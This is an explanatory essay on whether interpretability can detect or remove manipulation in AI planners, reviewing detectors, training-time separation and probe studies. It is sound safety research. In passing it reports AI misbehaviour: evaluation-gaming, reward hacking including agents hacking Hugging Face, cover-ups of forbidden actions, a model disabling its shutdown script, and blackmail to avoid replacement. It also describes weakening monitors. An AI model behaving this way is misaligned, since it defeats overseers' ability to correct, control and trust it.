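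All this assumes that open-ended learning changes the model's weights. One commenter suggested that an AI might instead keep notes and get better at using them, in which case a map of its weights would stay accurate and developers would have to read only the notes. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which people who have never seen linear algebra try to invent it in a relay, with one hour each and only written notes to pass on. He is sure they would fail, because it takes longer than an hour to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them. This is plausible for people, but it is weak evidence about a machine that reads much faster.

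If the premise holds, developers must keep maintaining the safeguard after the first search, but this could take less work than Byrnes suggests. An adult learns new facts about people every day, but their idea of what a person is changes very little, and an AI's central concepts might be similarly stable. Developers could then run an automated check on those concepts after each batch of learning, without studying the whole model again. The worry about competitors also depends on regulation, since a law requiring every developer to run these checks would remove much of the careless firm's advantage.

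### Applying the right concept to unfamiliar plans

Even a team that finds the right concept and keeps track of it still has to apply it to plans unlike anything in the training data. Byrnes argues that an abstract concept such as "human flourishing" is a fuzzy bundle of learned associations that no possible future matches perfectly. A powerful AI that looks for the closest match may therefore choose something bizarre, such as an endless game of The Sims in place of real people.

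The developers face a similar difficulty with manipulation, which they want the AI to avoid. A planner that avoids everything resembling known manipulation will be left with kinds of influence that nobody has classified. It might release true results one at a time, on days when it predicts that the funder will be in a good mood. People would disagree about whether this is manipulation, so a concept learned from people may not settle the question.

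Byrnes also points out that the concept has to apply to the AI's own conduct. An AI that learns about deception by watching videos in which Alice deceives Bob may come to dislike deception by anyone. He would find such an AI terrifying, since it might take drastic steps to stop people deceiving each other. Developers want the AI to avoid deceiving people itself, and he doesn't know a reliable way to teach it this with examples of people deceiving each other.

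He is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitor could notice when an AI's concepts are breaking down, perhaps because signals that normally agree have started to diverge. He has no good answer to what should happen next. If the AI abandons every doubtful plan, it may do nothing, and its developers will relax the rule until the AI is useful again. They could have the AI stop and show them its activations, but he doubts that they will have the staff or the tools to keep up. They could also train it to want to ask for guidance, but that desire also depends on a learned concept, which the AI would have to extend to odd cases, such as a supervisor who is drunk.

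John Wentworth was more hopeful in a discussion with Byrnes. Someone who grew up in a desert may have no concept of snow but could easily learn it, and Wentworth expects an AI's new concepts to be learnable in the same way. If he is right, a capable AI should be good at predicting how people would judge an unfamiliar plan, without needing human feelings of its own. Byrnes doubted that a system could separate this kind of judgement from the rest of human thought. For manipulation, developers would also have to specify whether the AI should predict people's judgement before or after it has influenced them.

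Byrnes still supports interpretability as one component of a safety plan, and he proposed a way to use learned concepts in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). Developers would train a predictor, from labelled examples, to recognise when the AI's thoughts involve a chosen concept, and then use its output to shape the AI's goals. One of the predictors he has suggested would recognise plans that do not deceive or manipulate anyone. Developers could train it without decoding the rest of the world model. He had no strong reason to believe that the 2023 plan would lead to a good future, or that it wouldn't.

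## The views that give up the full map: narrow detectors, or separation during training

Some researchers accept much of what Byrnes says about scale but still expect to find something useful inside a model. Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic now look for narrow signals, such as signs that a model is lying, and judge them by how well they work on real problems. Other researchers want designers to control during training where a model stores its knowledge of people, so that nobody has to search for it later.

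### Narrow detectors tested on real problems

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering, which means working out all the algorithms that a trained network has learned. In September 2025, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by reporting that Nanda thought the most ambitious version of this goal was "probably dead". That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) described the team's new approach. The team picks a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, finds a task on today's models that can stand in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. If the problem is deception by future systems, the task might be to catch current models lying when someone asks whether they faked a test.

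The change happened partly because new kinds of research became possible. Recent models scheme, cheat and detect when they are being tested, so researchers can study behaviour that earlier models didn't show. Researchers can also train a model to have a particular flaw, then check whether their methods find it.

The team was also disappointed with its progress. When a researcher disables one component of a network, others often compensate, which obscures what the component did. Models that use tools and act over many steps are even harder to reverse-engineer. Nanda and colleagues now think that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to understand. They are willing to leave those rules unstudied, which could be a serious omission if skill at manipulating people consists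 largely of such rules, as in Byrnes's example of the charismatic salesperson.

The team moved towards simpler tools after working on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. The team spent the first half of 2024 trying to improve the technique, largely by making the rebuilt activations more accurate. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he hadn't learned much from this. The team learned more when it used the autoencoders for a specific task. It had predicted that a probe built on their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simple probes and steering worked better when researchers already had a concept in mind. Anyone searching for manipulation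 does, so the lesson is to collect examples of it instead of decomposing the whole model.

Nanda's team cites a case at Anthropic to show how little understanding a useful result can require. In Anthropic's usual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team took the difference in activations between two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

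Nanda and colleagues point out that the subtracted vector might have contained something related to misbehaviour, though they doubt it. If it did, subtracting it would have caused the behaviour it seemed to reveal. They also report that several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but, unlike the successful one, didn't lead it to attempt blackmail. A vector that stops a model from talking about manipulation might likewise not change whether it manipulates anyone.

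Lindsey's team has since changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now favours research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misalignment that they don't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

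One of Lindsey's reasons is that developers may soon learn less from what a model writes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of bad intentions. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents often need to know what the model was "thinking", which its written reasoning may not show.

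A year earlier, reading a model's written reasoning was often enough. Nanda's team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the team told the model that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, so they never needed to examine its activations. If models do more of their thinking without writing it down, reading their reasoning will work less often and detectors that read activations will be more valuable.

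Nanda and colleagues address the objection that they are just giving up, and answer, "In a strictly technical sense yes". They still regard full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but they no longer expect to inspect a whole model and conclude that it contains no deception. Lindsey's team is unlikely to guarantee this soon either, while it favours work that will be useful within 18 months.

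In the comments under the DeepMind post, one reader objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so demanding results within ten years may steer people away from the most important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, which could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Both could be right. A theory of how networks represent people might eventually be more useful than any number of detectors, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop, and developers have to check the models they are building now.

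A manipulation detector would succeed if it raised an alarm when the solar cell planner settled on the exaggerated report, before the funder read it. It would have to do this more reliably than a person or another AI that only reads the report. It would also need a low false alarm rate. Suppose 100 of every million plans are manipulative and the detector catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the honest plans, investigators will have about 10,000 false alarms to sort through. Manipulation doesn't have to be one concept for this to work, because developers could train separate detectors for false claims, flattery and threats.

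Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for a different kind of misbehaviour, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. In one serious case in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation. Goodfire found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and its probes can detect this signal in real time. But cheating is usually easier to label than manipulation. An investigator can check whether an agent copied the answers to a test, while people disagree about whether a flattering email is manipulative.

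The main weakness of this approach is that a detector covers only what its makers tested it on. Nanda and colleagues imagine a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss real strategic deception. A manipulation detector could fail in the same way if all its training examples involve an explicit plan to mislead someone. The solar cell planner, for example, might choose the true but misleading report without any such plan, because it predicts that the report will bring in more money.

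Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers keep attacking their own tests and replace any test that no longer tracks the real goal. These attacks will find only the gaps that somebody thinks to look for. An alarm from a good detector is therefore strong evidence against a plan, but the absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence that the plan is honest.

### Separation during training

An AI that learns to help with machine-learning research may also learn human psychology, as part of the general world model it uses to predict text. In a talk called *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) wished for a model that could help people without "thinking so much about how to game us". The talk introduced gradient routing, a training method designed to confine a capability to a chosen part of a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) developed the method in a paper also called *Gradient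 Routing*.

The research agenda *Selective modularity* builds a safety plan on this method. It starts from the premise that researchers are far from being able to reverse-engineer a whole network, but that understanding the few operations that matter most for safety might be enough. Nanda's team reached a similar conclusion. Designers could choose in advance where the network will learn those operations. If only one region can learn from the data on a subject, that region should contain what the network needs to handle the subject well, and researchers will have much less to search.

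The agenda proposes to train a model on a broad collection of text, such as the whole internet, confine a few "load-bearing" concepts about humanity to a separate region of the model, and then delete that region. This might produce a research assistant that is good at physics but ignorant of human society, cybersecurity and its own situation. Designers could instead try to filter information about people out of the training data, but it appears there in so many subtle ways that they might have to throw most of the data away.

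This plan depends on an effect called absorption. Once a network has learned a feature in one place, further training is less likely to create a second version elsewhere, because the network can already use the first. In one experiment, researchers confined the word "California" to a single dimension of the activations, and other features related to US states ended up in that dimension too. If knowledge of people is absorbed in the same way, designers won't have to label every sentence that reveals something about people.

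Having fewer duplicates to worry about would also give them a big advantage over a search after training. But the names of states are a small, tidy group, so the experiment is only weak evidence about everything a network knows about people.

Designers could also keep the model's knowledge of people and limit how feedback changes that knowledge. Supporters of the agenda give the example of separating a model's representation of humans from its representation of mathematics. Suppose people grade a model's proofs and tend to give higher marks to those with a confident tone. Ordinary training could make the model better at proofs or better at impressing the graders, since both raise its marks. If the feedback can change only the part of the model that represents mathematics, the model should have less opportunity to learn the graders' weaknesses.

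Mathematics is an unusually easy case because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of what the graders think. If the designers of the solar cell planner let feedback change only the region for materials, the model would not learn from that feedback how to write a clear and honest funding application.

Supporters also hope that a model without certain concepts would not learn bad habits from accidental successes. If it happened to do something subversive and got a higher reward, it would have no concept of controlling its surroundings, so the episode might have no more effect than random noise. This seems too hopeful for a planner that repeats whatever works, since a statistical link between glowing reports and bigger budgets would be enough for it to keep producing glowing reports.

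On this view, designers would succeed against manipulation if they could delete the region that holds knowledge about people and get a model that is still good at materials science but very bad at predicting what will persuade a funder. They could test this before release by training the model hard on the missing skill. If the skill came back quickly, the knowledge was probably still in the network. *Selective modularity* counts being able to run this test as an important advantage, because designers have no equally direct way to check in advance that a model will generalise as they want.

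Isolating manipulation alone would be harder. The first experiments on language models sorted individual words without regard to context, which won't work for an abstract concept such as honesty. *Selective modularity* points out that the honesty of a sentence depends partly on what the model believes. "The new coating is ready" is honest if the model believes it and deceptive if it doesn't. Designers could use a classifier or a probe to assign text to regions, but the separation would then depend on the quality of the detector. Passages that contain manipulation also teach a model many other things its designers want it to learn.

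The partition may also leak. In the agenda's terms, capabilities are entangled when learning one also produces the other. For example, a small network that learned to compress and rebuild images of the digits 0 to 4 could also rebuild 5 to 9 accurately. A network that learns from economics, history and animal behaviour may likewise learn a good deal about people, and keep that knowledge after designers delete the region meant to hold it. By Kumar and Garrabrant's reasoning about audits, even a small leak could be harmful.

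Absorption works against this, but it is unclear which effect would be stronger for something as pervasive as knowledge of people. Larger experiments have covered much narrower subjects. For example, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) isolated virology in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

Separation is also difficult to add after the main training, when most of the network's internal structure is in place, because developers have to label a concept while the network is learning it. They can, however, add a detector to any finished model whose activations they can read.

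### Where the views disagree

| View | Can people read the world model? | Must manipulation be one concept? | How could developers verify what they find? | Would acting on it help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model is readable | Yes, once someone works out its format | Yes, for a clean removal | Decode the model and check for duplicates | Yes, and access to the whole model may be enough for alignment |
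| The search will fail or will not help | Not in full, though a search for a few concepts might succeed | No, because a planner can manipulate people without using the concept | With difficulty, since the model keeps changing as it learns | Not much, if the AI's goals still favour manipulation |
| Narrow detectors | Only in part | No, because developers can build several detectors | Test the detector on real cases and compare it with simpler methods | Yes, for the kinds of manipulation it can detect |
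| Separation during training | They need to reach only the chosen region | No, if the region holds all knowledge of people | Delete the region and try to train the knowledge back in | Yes, for tasks that need little knowledge of people, unless the partition leaks |

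## Whether learned world models hold readable representations of objects and people

These views differ partly on whether an outsider can find recognisable things inside a trained network, and experiments can check this. Researchers have good evidence that it is possible for objects in simple games, where they know the right answer for every position. They have also decoded many facts about people, but it is often unclear what those results show.

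### What counts as a learned world model

A simple readout alone lets in trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add several conditions to their definition of a world model.

A world model counts as learned only if an equally simple readout of the raw input fails to recover the same information. For example, if a network receives a pendulum's angle at successive moments, the pendulum's position and speed can both be calculated from a few readings. Finding its full state inside the network is therefore no evidence that training achieved anything. As a further control, researchers can try the readout on a network with random weights.

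A world model is emergent if the network's output doesn't already contain it. A network trained to label reviews as happy or angry has to represent the reviewer's mood, so finding that representation is less interesting than finding one in a network trained only to predict the next character.

The model is causal if later computation uses it. The team that found the reviewer-mood neuron tested this by fixing the neuron's value while the network generated text. The text was negative when the value was zero and positive when it was one. The neuron is only a partial model because it affects the tone but doesn't determine which character comes next. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete model in a system like ChatGPT.

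A world model can also be local, meaning it works only in some situations. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most researchers can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, a representation of people found in ordinary conversations may not be the one the solar cell planner uses when it compares budgets.

### Othello-GPT and the wrong vocabulary

The best-known test of these ideas uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's discs, so one move can change colours on the far side of the board. In 2022 Kenneth Li, first author of the criteria above, and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from random games. The model, Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves without being given any board positions.

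Li's team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, did badly. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of computation, were right about 98% of the time. When the researchers used the nonlinear probes to edit the stored board, the model chose moves that were legal on the edited board. The model seemed to store the board in a form that no linear probe could recover.

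In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the board from the model when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", after linear probes for "black" and "white" had failed. The model predicts both players' moves, and it stores whether a disc belongs to the player about to move.

A linear probe cannot work out a disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player. Let *t* be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Let *m* be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. A disc is black when *t* × *m* = 1 and white when *t* × *m* = −1. A linear probe can compute any weighted sum of *t* and *m*, but no weighted sum has the same sign as the product in all four cases. A black disc shifts the activation in one direction on Black's turns and in the opposite direction on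 White's, so the two effects cancel out over a whole game.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared these scores with those of a much simpler method. A classifier that uses which player placed each disc, but not the flips, gets 80% of the squares right. The linear probe for black and white gets only 74%, so it provides no evidence that the model tracks flips. With "mine" and "theirs" as the labels, the simple classifier gets 81% and the linear probe gets 99%.

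A search for "human" or "manipulation" could fail in the same way if the network divides the world into different categories than the searchers do. The Othello researchers knew the true state of every square, and non-linear probes had already shown that the information was there, so they had good reason to keep looking. A search for humans or manipulation would lack both advantages. Li and colleagues also note that later studies found the model using brittle rules of thumb alongside its internal board, so the board explains only part of the model's behavior.

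### World models for Atari games

Othello-GPT's world model is implicit in a network that predicts text. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems built as world models. Both learn to predict the next frame of a video game so that an agent can practise on the predictions. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image.

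Zhang collected 10,000 frames each from Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. For each frame, Zhang took the exact position of every object from the Atari console's memory. At each layer, Zhang trained a linear probe and a small neural network to predict these positions. The table gives the best results for Breakout as *R*², where 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative number is worse.

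| Source of the prediction | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, non-linear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The paddle and the game score have the highest probe results but are the weakest evidence, because the raw pixels already predict them almost perfectly and they therefore fail Li and colleagues' condition for a learned world model. The ball is much better evidence, because the pixels are useless for predicting it and both models' activations predict it fairly well. Non-linear probes add at most 0.10, so a linear probe can read most of the information. In Pong, where the scene is simpler, linear probes for the ball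 reached 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

The choice of layer also matters. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored −0.27 and the non-linear probe scored 0.91. Anyone who had tried only a linear probe on that layer would have concluded that the model no longer represented the ball's horizontal position there.

Zhang also shifted IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found. Bigger shifts changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because a bigger shift in almost any direction would probably disturb a network more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether shifting the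 model's representation of the ball to the left made the predicted ball appear further left. The Othello experiments included an equivalent check, which tested whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the edited board.

Neither game contains people. The closest thing is the opponent's paddle in Pong, and Zhang probed for its position, not for what the opponent would do next.

### Tools for other kinds of world model

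Researchers have usually had to rewrite their tools for each new world model design. *One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldModelLens, open-source software that treats every world model as the same four operations: turning an observation into an internal state, moving that state forward one step, supplying a starting state, and drawing a sample when the state is partly random. Other parts, such as a reward predictor, are optional. Researchers can write a probe or an intervention once and run it on Dreamer, IRIS and several other model families.

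Two of its functions would be especially useful for studying a planner. One records the model's activations at each step as it predicts a future without further observations. The other replays a sequence with one activation changed, so a researcher can see how the predicted future differs. A team studying the solar cell planner could edit what seems to represent the funder's opinion of a report and check whether the predicted budget changes. Keeping the software attached but inactive slowed the model by about 12%, while recording every activation made it almost seven times slower.

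The developers have so far demonstrated all the tools on only one model, I-JEPA, which predicts internal representations of the hidden parts of an image. They ranked image patches by how much attention each received inside the network and by how much each affected the prediction. The two rankings showed no clear agreement in three of the four layers, so a team that looked only at attention could misjudge which information a world model uses. The software is still at an early stage, and some of the included models are re-implementations instead of the published versions. It makes searching for representations of people more convenient, but a team still has to decide which concepts to look for.

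### Evidence from behaviour

Keyon Vafa and colleagues test for world models by examining how networks behave. Their work includes the model that gave good directions around Manhattan until researchers closed 1% of the streets. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a more general test. The researchers repeatedly train a network on small artificial datasets that fit a proposed world model, then study how it generalizes beyond them. If the network has learned to predict planetary orbits, for example, they can check whether it generalizes in line with Newton's laws. A network could predict orbits very well and still fail this test if it relied on rules of thumb that work only for orbits.

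*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* argues that a poor result may only mean that the test failed to bring out what the network has learned. Anyone who claims that a network lacks a robust world model should either look inside it or explain why the test was thorough enough. Good performance can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that a program could perfectly predict the next board in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but they think it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

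### What networks represent about their users

Language models adapt their answers to the person they seem to be talking to, so researchers have looked for representations of the user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes linear probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in a version of Llama 2. The researchers used thousands of synthetic conversations, and the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

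Garg got almost the same results from the text alone, using a classifier that only counted short sequences in the conversations. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, and every published score fell within its margin of error. Someone who writes a conversation to reveal that the user is a teenager will fill it with clues. Garg concludes that the published scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

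Probe scores on scripted clues are also a poor guide to performance on real conversations. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes reached 100% accuracy on scripted introductions. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained similar probes in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*. On a scale from 0 to 1 that weights each category equally, the probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on scripted clues but only about 0.4 on natural conversations.

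Holmov and colleagues proposed a different way to get labels. They gave a model a natural conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user, including income, emotional state and whether the user meant harm, and used its answers as the labels. They then trained one step to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers, and a second step to add these to the activations of another copy that had not seen the conversation. They adjusted both steps until the second copy gave similar answers. Probes on the 128 numbers scored between 0.66 and 0.68 on natural conversations. These scores measure agreement with the model's guesses, which may be wrong about the user.

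The 128 numbers also affect the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1, editing them changed the model's answer about a chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for similar edits to the full activations. When the researchers made the user seem well-meaning instead of hostile, the model's refusals of the same harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. But the edits also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time.

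Four of the traits lay along almost the same direction: the user's intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and manner towards the assistant. The network hardly separates these traits, although the researchers labelled them separately. This is similar to the problem with Othello, and a search for several kinds of manipulation could have the same problem.

Holmov and colleagues found some support for the view that different systems form the same concepts. They rotated one model's representation of the user to fit another model and copied it across. When the two models' guesses about the user differed, the second model's guess changed to match the first's 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 30% after a random rotation. The three models in the study are similar in size and were all trained on human text, so this is a fairly easy test of convergence.

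Other studies suggest that networks often represent a person's writing more clearly than the person. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), probes distinguished writing styles associated with men and with women 98.8% of the time, but identified the gender of the name at the end of a message only 71.7% of the time. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) had a better check than most studies because the researchers knew what 1,500 people had reviewed. The model's activations grouped written profiles of these people by wording rather than taste. A probe for each person's main genre was right 44.9% of the time, less than the 53% that always guessing romance would have achieved.

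A neuron that causally affects a model's guess about a person can still be hard to interpret. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traced a model's guesses about a user's gender, country, occupation and religion to individual neurons. The model was given a user's statement about themselves, such as a liking for heavy weights, and filled in a Wikipedia-style summary box. One neuron in the gender task responded to the word "gender" in the box, so it may help produce the guess without representing anything about the user.

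### What networks represent about other people's beliefs

To mislead a funder deliberately, a planner has to represent what the funder believes separately from what is true. Psychologists test this ability in children with false-belief stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on two small language models could recover both the main character's belief and that of an all-knowing reader, with a bias towards the reader's. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) describes similar representations in models that also process images or video. According to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), steering a model along the directions that encode these beliefs changes its answers, and the representations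 improve with model size. However, the representation of another person's belief is sensitive to prompt changes that shouldn't matter.

These results show that a network can keep two versions of events apart, but it could do that without representing a mind. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) investigated this with three kinds of prompt in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. In one, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away before its owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. The third is computer code that either copies a list, so the copy keeps its old values when the original changes, or gives the same list a second name, so the change appears under both names.

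The researchers worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which has 1,920 attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). They copied the output of one head at a time from one prompt into another and measured how the answer changed. Heads in the middle layers responded to whether the belief, photograph or list was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The pattern of effects for outdated beliefs had a correlation of 0.76 with the pattern for photographs and 0.90 with the pattern for code.

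They then steered 22 of the middle-layer heads on the belief stories, comparing each direction with a random one. A direction from the belief stories shifted the balance between the two possible answers by 20.9 units, one from the photographs by 23.2, and one from the code by 15.6. The belief direction transferred less well to code, where it had only 36% of the effect of the code direction.

A team that searched with false-belief stories could therefore find a strong, causal direction and label it "what someone else believes" when it means something closer to "this record is out of date". Deleting the direction might make a planner worse at modeling a misinformed funder, but it might also make the planner worse at handling old photographs and copied data.

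Sahin and colleagues do not rule out other mechanisms that are specific to beliefs. They used short stories from three templates, each with a single change, and did not test intentions, desires or beliefs about beliefs. In human brains, one region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs, and a larger model or a different task might reveal something similar. The result may not extend to more complicated stories either. In 2025, other researchers used software to search for especially difficult stories, and accuracy fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B.

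### One set of emotion directions for everybody

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. To find one direction for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write 1,200 short stories per emotion, averaged its activations over each emotion's stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

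In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) objected that studies of emotion in language models used texts with explicit emotion words, so the "emotion circuits" they found might only detect a word like "devastated". *Do LLMs “Feel”?* avoided this problem by using input texts without emotion words. Sofroniew and colleagues also tested their directions on messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one message, a user says they feel great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose in the message, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers.

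The directions also affect what the model does. In one test scenario, an AI assistant can avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive, and an early version of the model did so 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction made blackmail much more common, and strengthening the "calm" direction made it much rarer.

The original stories were about third parties, but the same directions were also active for users' messages and Claude's own replies. To find out whose emotion a direction represents, the researchers generated dialogues between a human and an AI and gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy AI. They then calculated four directions for each emotion, one for each combination of who had the emotion and whose turn it was.

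The model represented the human's emotion during the human's turns with almost the same direction as the AI's emotion during the AI's turns. The two directions for the emotion of whoever was not speaking were also very similar to each other, but they were nearly at right angles to the speaker's directions. The model therefore has one set of directions for the current speaker and another for the other party, and neither set is specific to humans or to AI. The researchers found much the same directions when they relabelled the participants "Person 1" and "Person 2".

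Like Othello-GPT, which represents pieces as "mine" and "theirs", the network represents a participant's role at that moment. An outsider would probably have started with fixed labels such as "black" or "human".

The emotion directions are also local, meaning they represent the emotion relevant to the text the model is about to produce rather than continuously tracking how anyone feels. If a text describes a calm person and an anxious one, the "calm" direction becomes active again when the text returns to the calm person. The model seems to retrieve the emotion from the earlier text when it becomes relevant.

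Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting record of emotions, including those a character hides. They trained a classifier to choose between 15 emotions, and it identified hidden ones correctly 76% of the time, compared with 7% expected by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded weakly, and mostly to passages with little emotional content. They suspect it had learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting record may exist in a non-linear form, or the model may reconstruct the emotion from earlier text each time.

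*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) disputes the claim that Claude has "functional emotions", partly because human emotions have variable signatures in the brain, while the signatures in Claude are consistent. This criticism matters less for the safeguard, since a planner can represent a funder's anxiety without having emotions itself.

### Whether "human" can be isolated from "agent" or "self"

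Suppose developers want to stop the solar cell planner from exploiting a funder's fear, and the planner represents emotions as Claude Sonnet 4.5 does. Deleting the general direction for fear would also remove it from characters in stories and from the planner's own role. The developers could delete only the direction for the other speaker's fear, but the other speaker may be another AI. The planner might also try to frighten someone outside the conversation, such as the funder's manager. Sofroniew and colleagues found signs that the other-speaker directions partly represent how the present speaker might react, so deleting them could also make the planner worse at comforting someone.

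Claude may still have a separate representation of humans. Sofroniew and colleagues relied on synthetic texts, and they say they cannot rule out representations specific to the Assistant, the character that Claude plays. Othello-GPT is a reason not to treat one failed search as conclusive. Claude must also have some way of telling its own turns from the user's, because it answers in the right role. When the researchers used messages that called for a reply with a different emotion, the activity of the emotion directions at the end of the message correlated only weakly with their activity just before the reply (0.11).

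Even a representation that researchers extract specifically for the user may cover other people. When Holmov and colleagues edited a model's representation of the user's traits, the protagonist of a story it wrote could change too. The model may have been adapting the story to its reader, or the edit may have changed how it represented people in general.

Related work that Sahin and colleagues discuss suggests how a network might distinguish between people without a separate region for each. The network attaches an identifier to a piece of stored information and copies the same identifier to the place where it later uses that information. Attention then matches the two copies. If a planner works this way, its representation of the funder could be little more than an identifier linked to general features for fear, outdated information and money. Developers could delete the funder's identifier,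 but the planner could create another for the next person it encounters.

Shared features are a smaller problem for monitoring than for deletion. A monitor could look for a combination of features, such as another party's fear together with a plan that increases it, and a false alarm about a fictional character does much less damage than a deletion. The monitor would still need a way to detect whether the other party is a real person.

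### A paddle position and a state of mind

For each frame of Breakout, the console's memory contains the paddle's position, so Zhang could count every error. No such record exists of a funder's state of mind, so researchers have used substitutes such as false-belief stories, where the writer decides what a character believes, and scripted conversations, where the script specifies the user's age or gender. Both provide definite answers, but real people leave fewer clues, and some hide what they think.

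Holmov and colleagues point out that "a model's belief about its user has no external ground truth". A survey could establish a user's income, but not what income the model had inferred. The safeguard depends on what the model has inferred, because a planner acts on its predictions whether or not they are right. A planner that wrongly represents a confident funder as anxious may still choose a plan that exploits anxiety.

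Asking the model is only a partial solution. Holmov and colleagues varied the wording of their questions and the order of the answer choices, but acknowledge that the results may still depend on how they asked. They also had to choose the 13 traits in advance, so their method could miss anything about the user they didn't think to ask about. A planner that had learned to mislead people might also give false answers.

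The Tylenol example shows how easily an observer could misread an activation. The "terrified" direction became more active while the model read the words of a user who said they felt great. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment that the situation was dangerous, which seems right. But a monitor that used the direction to measure the user's mood would have wrongly reported that the user was frightened.

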